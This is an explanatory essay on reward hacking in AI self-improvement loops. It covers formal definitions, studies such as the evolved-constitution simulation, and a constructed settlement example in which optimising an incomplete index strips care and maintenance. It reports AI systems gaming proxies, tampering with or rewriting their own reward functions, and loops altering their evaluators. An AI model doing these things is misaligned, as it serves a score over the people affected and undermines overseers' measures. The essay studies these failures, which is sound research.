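# Reward hacking in open-ended AI self-improvement without a clear measure of success

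## The self-improvement loop and the score it steers by

A self-improvement loop is a process in which an AI system proposes changes to itself or to something it manages, scores them, and builds the next round on those it keeps. Reward hacking is a failure in which the score goes up in a way that does not serve, or even harms, the purpose behind it. Programs that revised their own problem-solving rules existed by the early 1980s. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as now moving from research prototypes into deployed systems.

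Reward hacking is hardest to deal with when nobody can define success exactly. A self-improvement loop that searches for mathematical proofs can run each one through a proof checker, but a loop that runs a community has no equivalent test. It optimizes a proxy score instead, which it may have written itself.

### One round of the loop

In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, built a small and unusually clear example of the self-improvement loop. His system, autoresearch, gives a coding agent the training code of a small language model. According to Karpathy's summary, reproduced in the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the edit, and repeats. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and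 found 20 changes that improved training time. As Kahn points out, the agent was tuning a different and much smaller model, not itself, but the cycle is the same in both cases.

In each round, the system proposes a changed version of whatever it is allowed to change. An evaluator, meaning whatever produces the score, then scores that version. If x is the current version, x′ the candidate and S the score, the simplest rule keeps x′ when S(x′) > S(x) and otherwise discards it. The next round starts from whichever version was kept. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a process in which the modified system also takes part in the next cycle, so a change can affect how well the system makes later changes.

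Some loops keep more than one variant after each round. In *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the system stores its variants in an archive and picks parents for the next round at random. A high score improves a variant's odds, and having already produced many working offspring lowers them. Weak variants stay available in case one leads to improvements later, but the score still determines where most of the effort goes.

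Even a score that hasn't been gamed can be a poor guide to which version a loop should build on. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites figures from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. An agent's own benchmark score correlated only weakly with the quality of its modified descendants, at 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A score pooled over the descendants did better, at 0.63 to 0.78. Duan et al. (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, similarly distinguish what a system's checking procedure accepts from how reliably the selection step identifies a real improvement.

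Discarding a change also assumes that the system can undo it. This is easy for a change to a file but much harder for a change to a town.

An open-ended loop has no final task or stopping point and keeps producing new changes and new aims, whereas many loops run until a budget or deadline stops them. Zhang and colleagues use "open-ended" for systems that keep inventing new and more complex things "without a fixed objective or predefined end". However, they ran their own experiments on finite benchmarks with a fixed evaluation procedure, and they state that the results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

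### What the loop can change

Ren and colleagues describe an agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t). Here θ is the weights of the underlying model, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ is the scaffold around the model: its prompts, memory, tools, and the control logic that determines what runs when. A loop can update either one without changing the other. Changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to reverse than changing the weights, which is slow and expensive and affects everything the model does.

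SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional video games, improves through changes to its weights. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a setup in which one model sets tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. All three use Google's Gemini models. Training on the scored attempts then produces a new version of the agent. One of the games was ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village and assigns villagers to jobs such as farming and gathering wood.

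*Hyperagents* leaves the weights frozen and changes code. Each agent is a single program, with one part that does the task and another that rewrites the program. The rewriting part can also rewrite itself, so the loop can change how it makes changes. This extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that edited its own code but followed fixed, handwritten instructions for finding improvements.

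A loop can also change the rules of an organisation. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, simulated a society of six language-model agents that gathered resources on a small grid for two building projects. The agents followed a "constitution", a ranked list of rules in plain English. After each simulation, another model read the logs and proposed amendments to the constitution, and the simulation ran again with the new rules but the same agents. After 30 iterations, the researchers took the constitution with the highest score.

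These systems are no longer rare, though claims of self-improvement are evidently more common than proof that it works. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AI agents as already used extensively across AI research and development, but adds that how well self-improvement loops raise the efficiency of frontier research "remains unclear". *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* lists more than a dozen robot systems whose developers describe them in terms of recursive self-improvement. Some of these systems have run only in simulation.

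### Who or what produces the score

The strictest proposed evaluator is a mathematical proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Such proofs are impractical to obtain in real settings, and later systems named after the Gödel Machine instead test how well the new version performs.

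For code, the evaluator is usually a fixed test suite, and the score is the number of tests passed. For the simulated society it was a formula. Kumar and colleagues computed a "Societal Stability Score" as

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

where P is how much of the building projects the agents completed, V is the fraction of agents still alive at the end, and C is how often they attacked or stole from each other. For SIMA 2 the evaluator was a model. Gemini watched a video of each attempt and gave it between 0 and 100 points under a written rubric, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric rewarded finishing the task and also avoiding unnecessary actions. The team tuned its wording until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of examples.

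People can also be the evaluator. Ren and colleagues note that EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own rules of thumb, depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and prune unproductive rules. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), a follow-up to the constitution experiment, compared rules from an outside optimiser with rules that the simulated agents made for themselves. In the self-governing version, each agent could propose up to two amendments every ten turns, and a majority vote decided which ones passed, where other systems use a formula.

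Finally, the system can help change its own evaluator. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built, improves its evaluators alongside the agents they score. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of real examples with known answers, and the evaluators stay frozen between replacements. Karpathy took a more conservative approach, with a single metric and written instructions about what the agent must not change. *Hyperagents* also keeps its evaluation fixed in the main experiments, although the paper concedes that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify the evaluation too.

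### Goals with and without a crisp test

A crisp success metric is a test, agreed in advance, whose result settles whether the goal was met. Checking a formal proof is the clearest example. A program goes through the proof line by line and accepts or rejects it, and anyone who runs the same program on the same proof gets the same answer.

Software has tests, but a program can pass all of them and still be too messy for any maintainer to accept. Iacob and colleagues mention two recent coding benchmarks that rank different models first, in part because one of them measures whether the code is fit to merge into a real project, not just whether it passes tests.

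No checker exists for the goal that a settlement should do well. The residents may disagree about what doing well means, some of its effects take years to show, and much of it is never recorded. A sensible reaction would be to use no score at all.

The loop needs a score to decide whether to keep or discard each change. Without a way to rank versions, the system can only keep every change or choose at random, and neither is improvement in any useful sense. People could judge each change by hand, and should when there are only a handful, but they can't deliberate over 700 proposals in two days. The speed that makes the loop attractive therefore pushes its designers towards an evaluator that is quick to run. Karpathy included this condition in his own claim for autoresearch, writing that it applies to "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more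 efficient proxy.

SIMA Team faced the same problem in their game worlds. Until recently, researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, had mostly avoided the questions of which goals to pursue and how to tell whether the agent is getting closer to them. In an open world with no built-in reward, someone has to answer both questions.

Once the loop has a score, "improvement" inside it means a higher score. Iacob and colleagues argue that the test defines progress as well as measuring it, and that an agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. That seems right as a description of what the loop selects for, since the selection step cannot distinguish a change that helps the residents but leaves the score unchanged from one that does nothing.

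Choosing the score is also a moral choice. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, citing welfare economics, that any specific formula for social welfare requires value judgments. Their weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 put productivity first, and the simulation could not have shown that this priority was correct.

### Proxies and reward hacking

The *true objective* is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the true objective. A *self-defined proxy* is one that the loop wrote or can revise. *Reward hacking*, or gaming the proxy, means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the true objective or that harms it.

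The classic example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The goal was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gave points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, knocking them over each time. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its score still averaged 20 percent above that of human players.

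The agent had not malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for hitting targets made circling a better strategy than racing. A more capable learner would therefore have circled more efficiently instead of returning to the race.

Reward hacking also occurs outside old games. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a collection of over three thousand examples, by its authors' own count.

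The boat could at least not edit the rule that awarded the points. A loop with a self-defined proxy can.

### The settlement example

The following example is constructed. It describes no real settlement, and "settlement health" is an invented index.

A settlement of a few hundred people hands the planning of its labour to an AI system. Each season the system divides the available working hours among four kinds of work:

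- **food**: farming, fishing and preserving;
- **building**: putting up new houses;
- **care**: nursing the sick, minding children and looking after the old;
- **maintenance**: repairing roofs, wells, tools and paths.

The four shares add up to one, so spending more time on one kind of work leaves less for the others. The residents have said little more than that they want the settlement to do well.

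The system needs a score to compare one division of labour with another, so it writes one:

H = aF + bB.

H is settlement health, F is the amount of food stored at the end of the season, B is the number of houses standing, and a and b are positive weights that the system chose. Each season the system tries a new division of labour and computes H. If H is higher than under the old division, the new one becomes the starting point for the next proposal. If not, the system goes back to the old one.

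The index is a reasonable first attempt, since food and houses are easy to count and everybody needs them. But it has no separate term for care or maintenance. The system registers the hours they take as hours that could have gone to farming or building, while a recovered patient adds nothing to H and a house with a leaking roof counts the same as a sound one.

If asked what doing well meant, the residents would mention the sick and the roofs, so both are part of the true objective even though nobody wrote them down. H is the proxy, and it is self-defined because the system can change a and b, or add and remove terms. The next season's comparison will then use the new formula.

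## What counts as gaming when the true goal is unwritten

Suppose that after three seasons settlement health has gone up by a fifth and the food stores are full, but twice as many sick people have nobody to nurse them. Most residents would say that the system had gamed the index. Supporting that claim requires comparing H with what the residents want, which they never wrote down. The two best-known formal definitions of reward hacking avoid this problem by assuming that a true reward exists. They are still a useful place to start because they show what a substitute for the true reward would have to do.

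### Two plans in the wrong order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, such as how to split the working hours when the stores are low. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the proxy, and J₂(π) the total it can expect under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

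J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the available policies include no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable.

In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can't raise its score by switching to a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot can raise its score from 0 to 1 by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean.

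Wrong weights can cause the same trouble. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts every room as 1 never puts two plans in the wrong order. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, 2 to 1, even though their true value is 2.5 and the kitchen's is 3. As a rule of thumb, the things a proxy leaves out must not together outweigh any single thing it includes. For settlement health, care and maintenance combined would have to matter no more than food alone and no more than houses alone, and few residents would agree that they do.

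The robot has only eight possible plans, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. An agent that may also choose its actions at random has infinitely many, and Skalse and colleagues proved a much stricter result for that case. Over the set of all such *stochastic* policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant, and so scores every policy equally, or if both rank all policies in the same order.

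The reasoning is easiest to follow for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then stick to one plan. If the proxy and the true reward never conflict, some plan is best under both and some plan is worst under both. Under each reward, any third plan, say a season with many hours of care, is worth as much as some gamble between those two. Suppose that under the proxy it equals a 30 percent chance of the best plan, but under the true reward it equals a 70 percent chance. A gamble with a 50 percent chance then beats the care-heavy plan on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two percentages match for every plan, in which case the proxy ranks all plans exactly as the true reward does. The theorem still applies if the agent is restricted to high-scoring policies or to policies that are nearly free of randomness.

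The exception is a finite list of policies, for which there is a proxy that differs from the true reward without ever contradicting it. One can construct this proxy by adjusting the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently are tied, and stopping before any pair switches order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line.

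This helps the settlement less than it seems to. If the residents allowed only six fixed plans, some imperfect index would rank the six without reversing any of the residents' preferences. But finding that index requires knowing how the residents rank the plans, and anyone who knew that could pick the best plan without an index.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" because it counts plans that score badly but do enormous good, even though a search for high scores is unlikely to find them. For example, they doubt that an agent learning to wash dishes would solve climate change. They also stress that a proxy can be hackable without having been hacked. The theorem shows that a bad switch exists, but not that a given loop will make it.

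### A proxy that worked until someone optimized it

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too restrictive to describe what makes a proxy reasonable. They start instead from how designers choose proxies. A designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a number that tracks the goal as long as people behave that way. Laidlaw and colleagues call the ordinary behaviour the *base policy*. A number qualifies as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward R across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimized for the proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy did:

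J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

The correlation requirement excludes cases where the proxy was never reasonable, such as optimizing the exact opposite of the goal and getting terrible results. The base policy sets the threshold, so mediocre results don't count as hacking if they are still better than those of ordinary behaviour.

One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the autonomous cars on speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so the highway ran freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward (higher is better) fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. It also fell below the base policy's level in the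 other four environments, including a simulated pandemic and an insulin controller.

For the settlement, the natural base policy is the way people divided their work before the system arrived. At that time, a full storehouse probably was correlated with a healthy population, because nobody moved nurses to farm work to fill it.

The same season can count as reward hacking under one definition but not the other. Suppose the residents would rate life at 50 under the old custom, 70 under the system's first plan, and 60 under its second plan, which has a higher H. The step from the first plan to the second is the reversal that Skalse and colleagues describe. Under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues it isn't reward hacking, because 60 is still higher than 50. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this second definition as the less strict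 of the two. For a self-improvement loop, the stricter definition gives earlier warning. The loop compares each version with the last one, so repeated reversals can erase most of an early gain before life gets worse than it was under the old custom.

Neither definition measures how bad the damage is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points for that. The baseline value V∅ is what people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of blocks where a player of the game Minecraft had built a city. An outcome V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

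V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

In the small grid example, the baseline value was about 7.8 and the orthogonal value was 0, so an outcome of 3.9, halfway between them, would be catastrophic to degree 0.5. Knocking over a vase leaves a robot barely below the baseline, while a settlement that loses its wells, roofs and everyone who knew how to nurse the sick ends up much closer to the orthogonal value.

### Failures that look like gaming

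A bad season doesn't by itself show that the system gamed anything. If the system is merely *incompetent*, the score H falls along with the residents' welfare, as when it has the fields sown too late and the harvest fails.

An agent that stumbles on a trick without understanding it is harder to classify. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants exploits in text games to see whether agents use them, raises the question of whether an agent that triggers one acted deliberately or was only exploring. Neither formal definition depends on the answer, because both compare outcomes, not motives. Both can therefore apply to the boat in CoastRunners, which presumably had no concept of cheating.

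Auditors who want to hold an agent responsible need a narrower rule. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counted an exploit attempt only when the agent's own commands revealed its purpose, for example when the agent edited the program that collects the results. The auditors could use the agent's stated reasoning as support but never required it, since models disclose very different amounts of it. Eleven cases were still borderline, and the auditors listed these separately and did not count them.

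*Overfitting* means fitting chance patterns in past data. Suppose the system tests hundreds of plans against the records of three warm years and picks one that relies on a cold-sensitive crop. H is high on those records but collapses in the first cold spring. New data reveal overfitting because H falls, but they don't reveal gaming, since a plan that moves nurses into the fields can raise H in warm and cold years alike.

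It is harder to say what counts as gaming when the evaluator is itself a trained model. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes how language models trained hard against a learned reward model overfit its quirks, and human judges then rate their output as worse. This is also reward hacking, because the score stays high while quality declines.

The system could also raise H without storing another sack of grain. This is *tampering*, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes two forms of it: changing the reward function and feeding it false information. In the settlement, counting the same barn twice would feed it false information. Raising the weight b just after a season of heavy building would change the reward function, but the system has permission to revise its weights, so it's unclear whether this counts as tampering.

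Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary between it and ordinary gaming imprecise. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes flawed scoring from an environment with too few constraints, and calls the distinction "necessarily fuzzy". It is still useful because a flawed score needs a new scoring rule, while a loophole in the environment needs a bug fix.

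The definition of gaming also affects how far a result can be generalized. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies under the heading of reward hacking and finds that they measured related but distinct things. Bondarenko and colleagues observed reasoning models gaming a specification. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks and found that the models then rewrote their own reward function in under 1 percent of cases in held-out environments. Because the training was artificial, the second result provides little evidence of how often ordinary gaming occurs.

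The last case is *honest disagreement*. Suppose the system moves hours from care to building. Half the residents approve, because their grown children need somewhere to live, and the other half are appalled. H has gone up, but the residents disagree about whether the settlement is better off. Nobody has fooled anybody, and a more accurate measurement wouldn't resolve the disagreement, so calling this gaming would mean siding with the residents who object.

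### What could stand in for a true reward

Disagreement of that kind is a problem for the formal definitions, because each of them needs one true reward to compare the proxy with. Marklund and colleagues make this assumption explicit by supposing that designers could write down their own preferences given enough time, so any uncertainty about those preferences comes from not having done the work yet. That is plausible for one person with a particular Minecraft city in mind, but much less so for several hundred people who haven't made up their minds or agreed with each other.

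One substitute is a hidden evaluation. A committee of residents could record untreated illness and leaking roofs each season without showing the figures to the system. If H rises while the hidden score falls, the committee calls it gaming. This would reveal the neglect of patients, and hidden checks can be a valuable safeguard whether or not they work as a definition of gaming.

But a hidden evaluation can't define gaming, because it is another proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, take it as an axiom that any evaluation people can carry out, whether it uses formulas, human raters or both, covers fewer dimensions of quality than the work has. Keeping the committee's list secret stops the system from aiming at it, but doesn't add what the list leaves out. If the list omits whether neighbours still eat together, common meals can disappear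 while both scores rise.

Laidlaw and colleagues faced this problem in their experiments. They had no true reward for language models trained on human preferences, so they used a larger and more robust reward model instead. They did not train a language model directly on that reward model, because they had found that it could be hacked too with enough optimization.

Another candidate is the judgement that the affected residents would reach once they knew the facts and had talked them over. This has an advantage over any list, because people can object to a loss that nobody thought to measure. But their judgement can change, and the system can influence how it changes.

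*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would never want this now, but he would always want it if he became a conspiracy theorist. Each exposure counts as −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his altered ones. A system that scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time and maximizes the total loses 100 on the first exposure and gains 100 on each one after that, so it converts him whenever there are more than two rounds. The paper calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by all the preferences the person might come to have.

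Sticking to the earlier preferences doesn't solve this. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows his initial preferences will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which preferences should count. All eight either permitted influence that people may not want or were so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

The same thing could happen in the settlement without any deceit. The system schedules building work in the evenings, so common meals stop. Two years later the residents, now used to eating at home, say after careful discussion that they don't miss the meals. If anyone had asked them before the change, they would have refused it. Both judgements are sincere and informed, but they conflict on whether the rise in H was an improvement.

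The remaining option is to wait and see whether the residents regret accepting the change. Their judgment would be based on experience, which no forecast has, but it would come too late to prevent any harm, and it would leave out anyone who had died from lack of nursing.

People can also feel no regret when something has gone wrong. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her stick to healthy food. The assistant has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries than when it nags her. She ends up eating badly and feeling truly content, which might have horrified her earlier self.

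Regret can also appear when nothing has gone wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants more than anything to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, only for him to dislike the life. His regret would then count against the help, even though he had wanted it. Similarly, the residents might regret a sensible planting plan because hail destroyed the crop.

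Since these substitutes fail for different reasons, their agreement is evidence of gaming. If H rises, the hidden figures worsen, the residents object once they hear the facts, and a year later they still wish they had refused, it is hard to deny that the system gamed the index. If the substitutes conflict, no formula can settle which of them to believe. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

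### The constitution study

The simulated society of Kumar and colleagues is a good test case because its score is explicit and its omissions are easy to see. Six agents played for 40 turns in two teams of three. One team had to bring in 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other 120 of stone and 30 of gems for a market. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had contributed least.

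Four of the six agents therefore had to go, whatever the constitution said. Survival could not exceed 33 percent, which limits the score S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C) to 0.6. The researchers compared four sets of rules over ten runs each:

| Rules | Score | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum (sabotage and hoard) | 0.000 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |
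| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by a language model in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved by the loop | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |

Survival and conflict were the same under the evolved rules as under "helpful, harmless, honest". The entire gain of 0.307 came from productivity, and the agents almost stopped talking to each other.

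Kumar and colleagues interpret this as better coordination. Under the top evolved rule, agents immediately deposit any resource their team needs. When everyone follows that rule, teammates can predict each other and have little reason to send messages. Under the "honest" rule, an agent already carrying wood spent its turn announcing where it had found the wood instead of depositing it.

The result may also reflect the scoring formula, which has no term for social actions. In this study, those include gifts as well as messages, and spending a turn on either takes it away from the projects. Another constitution, "Altruistic Helper", scored only 0.22 because agents passed resources to one another instead of depositing them. The model that revised the rules received the score, the productivity figure and the conflict rate, and its prompt included a question about whether agents were "wasting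 turns". Under one of the evolved rules, agents should avoid conflict because doing so "protects score".

To check whether their choice of weights had produced the result, the researchers also tried 27 weightings. They report that under all of them, the evolved rules beat the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules, which in turn beat the zero-sum rules. But the averages in the table guarantee that order under any positive weights, because at each step up the ranking, productivity is higher, survival is at least as high and conflict is no greater.

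Varying the weights of a formula's existing terms cannot reveal that the formula leaves out a value. If it also included a term for the share of social actions, the ranking of the evolved and the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules would flip once that term's weight passed about 0.5, the weight that productivity has. An appendix to the study puts the social share under the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules at only 42 to 45 percent, and with those figures the weight would have to be about 0.7 or more. Nobody should adopt such a term, since it would reward chatter, but the example shows that the ranking depends on what the formula includes.

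The three substitutes don't settle the matter either. The study's pass-or-fail condition could serve as a second evaluation; it requires both projects to be complete and each team to have a survivor. The ten runs under the evolved rules scored between 0.55 and 0.57, which implies productivity of 90 to 94 percent, so none finished both projects. "Helpful, harmless, honest" did no better on this condition, so it can't separate the two. Asking the agents for their considered judgement would be circular, because each agent's prompt contains the constitution it would be judging. Later regret can't be measured, because the simulation ends at turn 40 with two agents left.

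The productivity figures need some caution. As the study describes the rules, an agent gathers one unit per turn and eliminations limit a run to 180 agent-turns, but the projects need 300 units. A productivity of 91 percent should therefore be impossible, so either the description omits something or the figure is wrong.

Within the simulation, the coordination reading fits better. The messages served only to get the projects built, and the agents had no friendships to lose. The loop also didn't pick a measure that suited it, because Kumar and colleagues wrote the score and the loop could change only the rules. The other reading would become serious if someone used the same score to choose rules for people, because the score would rate a silent settlement above a sociable one whenever the silent one built more.

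## Why optimising an incomplete index harms what it leaves out

Unlike the simulated agents in the constitution study, the residents of a settlement have things to lose that no index mentions. The argument that a self-improvement loop will take those things from them has four premises:

1. The loop keeps changes that raise the index and discards the rest.
2. The index leaves out some things that people value.
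3. Those things use up resources, such as labour, that could raise the index instead.
4. The search is strong enough to find these trades.

If all four hold, the loop keeps moving labour from what the index omits to what it counts. This may not leave anyone worse off, because the gains may be worth more than the losses. The outcome depends on how much slack there was at the start and how badly people need what they lose.

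### The settlement in numbers

Suppose the constructed settlement has 100 units of labour each season. Before the system takes over, food, building, care and maintenance get 10 units each and the other 60 are idle. Returns diminish in every activity, so the first nurse does more good than the tenth. The example assumes that true welfare is

U = √food + √building + √care + √maintenance,

where each word stands for units of labour. No real settlement could write this formula down. The index is still H = aF + bB, now with both weights set to 1, and with food stores and houses that grow as the square root of the labour:

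H = √food + √building.

The last column below shows welfare if natural logarithms replace the square roots in U.

| Food | Building | Care | Maintenance | Idle | H | U | U with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 6.32 | 12.65 | 9.21 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 12.65 | 18.97 | 11.98 |
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 13.42 | 17.89 | 10.83 |
| 49 | 49 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14.00 | 16.00 | 7.78 |
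| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | no lower bound |

In the first step, the system puts idle people to work on farming and building, which doubles H and raises welfare by half. After that no idle labour is left, so the system can raise H only by taking labour from care and maintenance. The first unit of labour moved from care to farming adds about 0.08 to H but reduces care by about 0.16. The last two units moved, one from care and one from maintenance, raise H by 1 percent but lower welfare by nearly 12 percent.

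H does not show the turning point. The last idle unit put into farming raises H by 0.080 and the first unit taken from care raises it by 0.079, so anyone watching only the index would see steady, slightly slowing progress. Welfare is highest, at 20, when each activity gets 25 units. But H is only 10 at that division, so a loop that had already reached an H of 12.65 would discard it.

With square roots, the settlement still ends up better off, going from 12.65 to 14.14. Only the stricter definition, from Skalse and colleagues, would count this as reward hacking. The settlement gained only because so much of its labour was idle at the start. If each activity had started with more than 12.5 units, the same process would have left the residents worse off.

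With logarithms, welfare falls back to its starting level once care and maintenance are down to about 2 units each, and it then falls without limit as they approach zero. The square root suits things that people can do without, if unhappily, but the logarithm fits clean wells better, since no amount of stored grain makes up for having nothing to drink.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is the loop's keep-or-discard rule, but the system that proposes the changes may also respond to things outside the score. In Wang and Huang's model, a fraction λ of the agent's behaviour follows the score and the rest follows the true goal. They prove that any λ above zero leaves the unmeasured qualities with less effort than the best allocation would give them, at least when effort is equally productive everywhere. In the settlement, λ = 0.5 would give the second row of the table, with 40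 units each for food and building and 10 each for care and maintenance. Welfare would be 18.97, short of the ideal 20 but far above the start. Their theorem therefore establishes a shortfall from the ideal, but doesn't show that people would have been better off without the agent.

An omission matters less if the index picks up the missing thing indirectly. Nursing gets farmers back into the fields, which would raise H, so the system would have a reason to nurse a farmer with a broken leg but not an old man who will never work again. A neglected roof also lowers the count of houses eventually, when the house collapses, but that may be years after the system moved the roofers elsewhere.

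The third premise is false as long as labour is idle, which is why early results can look so good. Also, not everything competes with the index for resources. Sharpening tools helps the farmers too, and neighbours can be kind to each other without using any working hours. The harm falls on things that take time, space or money and contribute little to the index.

A very simple search would satisfy premise four here. From any row of the table, moving one unit from care to farming raises H immediately, so the system needs no foresight and no understanding of what it is giving up. It gets from the first row to the last in 80 single-unit moves, each of which it would accept because that move alone raises H.

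Noise could stop the system from stripping care. At the second row, moving one unit changes H by only 0.6 percent, and the weather probably changes a harvest by much more than that. A system that tested single units in real seasons would therefore keep or discard changes almost at random. It could get around this by averaging over many seasons, testing larger changes or using a simulation, but each of these would make it more likely to strip care as well as a better manager.

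### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this argument that doesn't depend on square roots. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only J < L of the attributes. The robot then changes the world continuously until the proxy reaches its maximum.

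In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If any care were left, the robot could remove a little, use the freed room for food and raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final. The result holds for any weights on the mentioned attributes. However, they point out that the final state may not be a bad one.

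The second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee the robot eventually drives welfare to a given level u or below, whatever method it uses to optimize. First, the possible states with welfare of at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, some unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum. Since u can be any number, there is no limit to the loss if that minimum can be arbitrarily low. The first condition is also necessary, because without it the robot could optimize some incomplete proxy while welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level.

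The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, or because costs rise as an attribute grows. The two versions of the settlement differ on the second condition. √care can't go below zero, so the loss from removing all care and maintenance is at most 6.32, whereas the logarithm has no lower bound.

The square-root settlement has the same mathematical form as an example in the paper about a system that recommends online content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and welfare is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which is the same as the settlement's limit of 100 units of labour if each attribute is the square root of the labour assigned to it. The recommender starts with high diversity and well-being, so there is more to lose than in the settlement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that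 optimising any pair of attributes eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

The theorem describes what happens if one fixed proxy is optimized to the end, for one person whose preferences don't change. It gives little information about how soon this happens. A loop with a small budget might stop while everybody is still gaining, but an open-ended loop can't be relied on to do so.

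### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Each could occur in the settlement.

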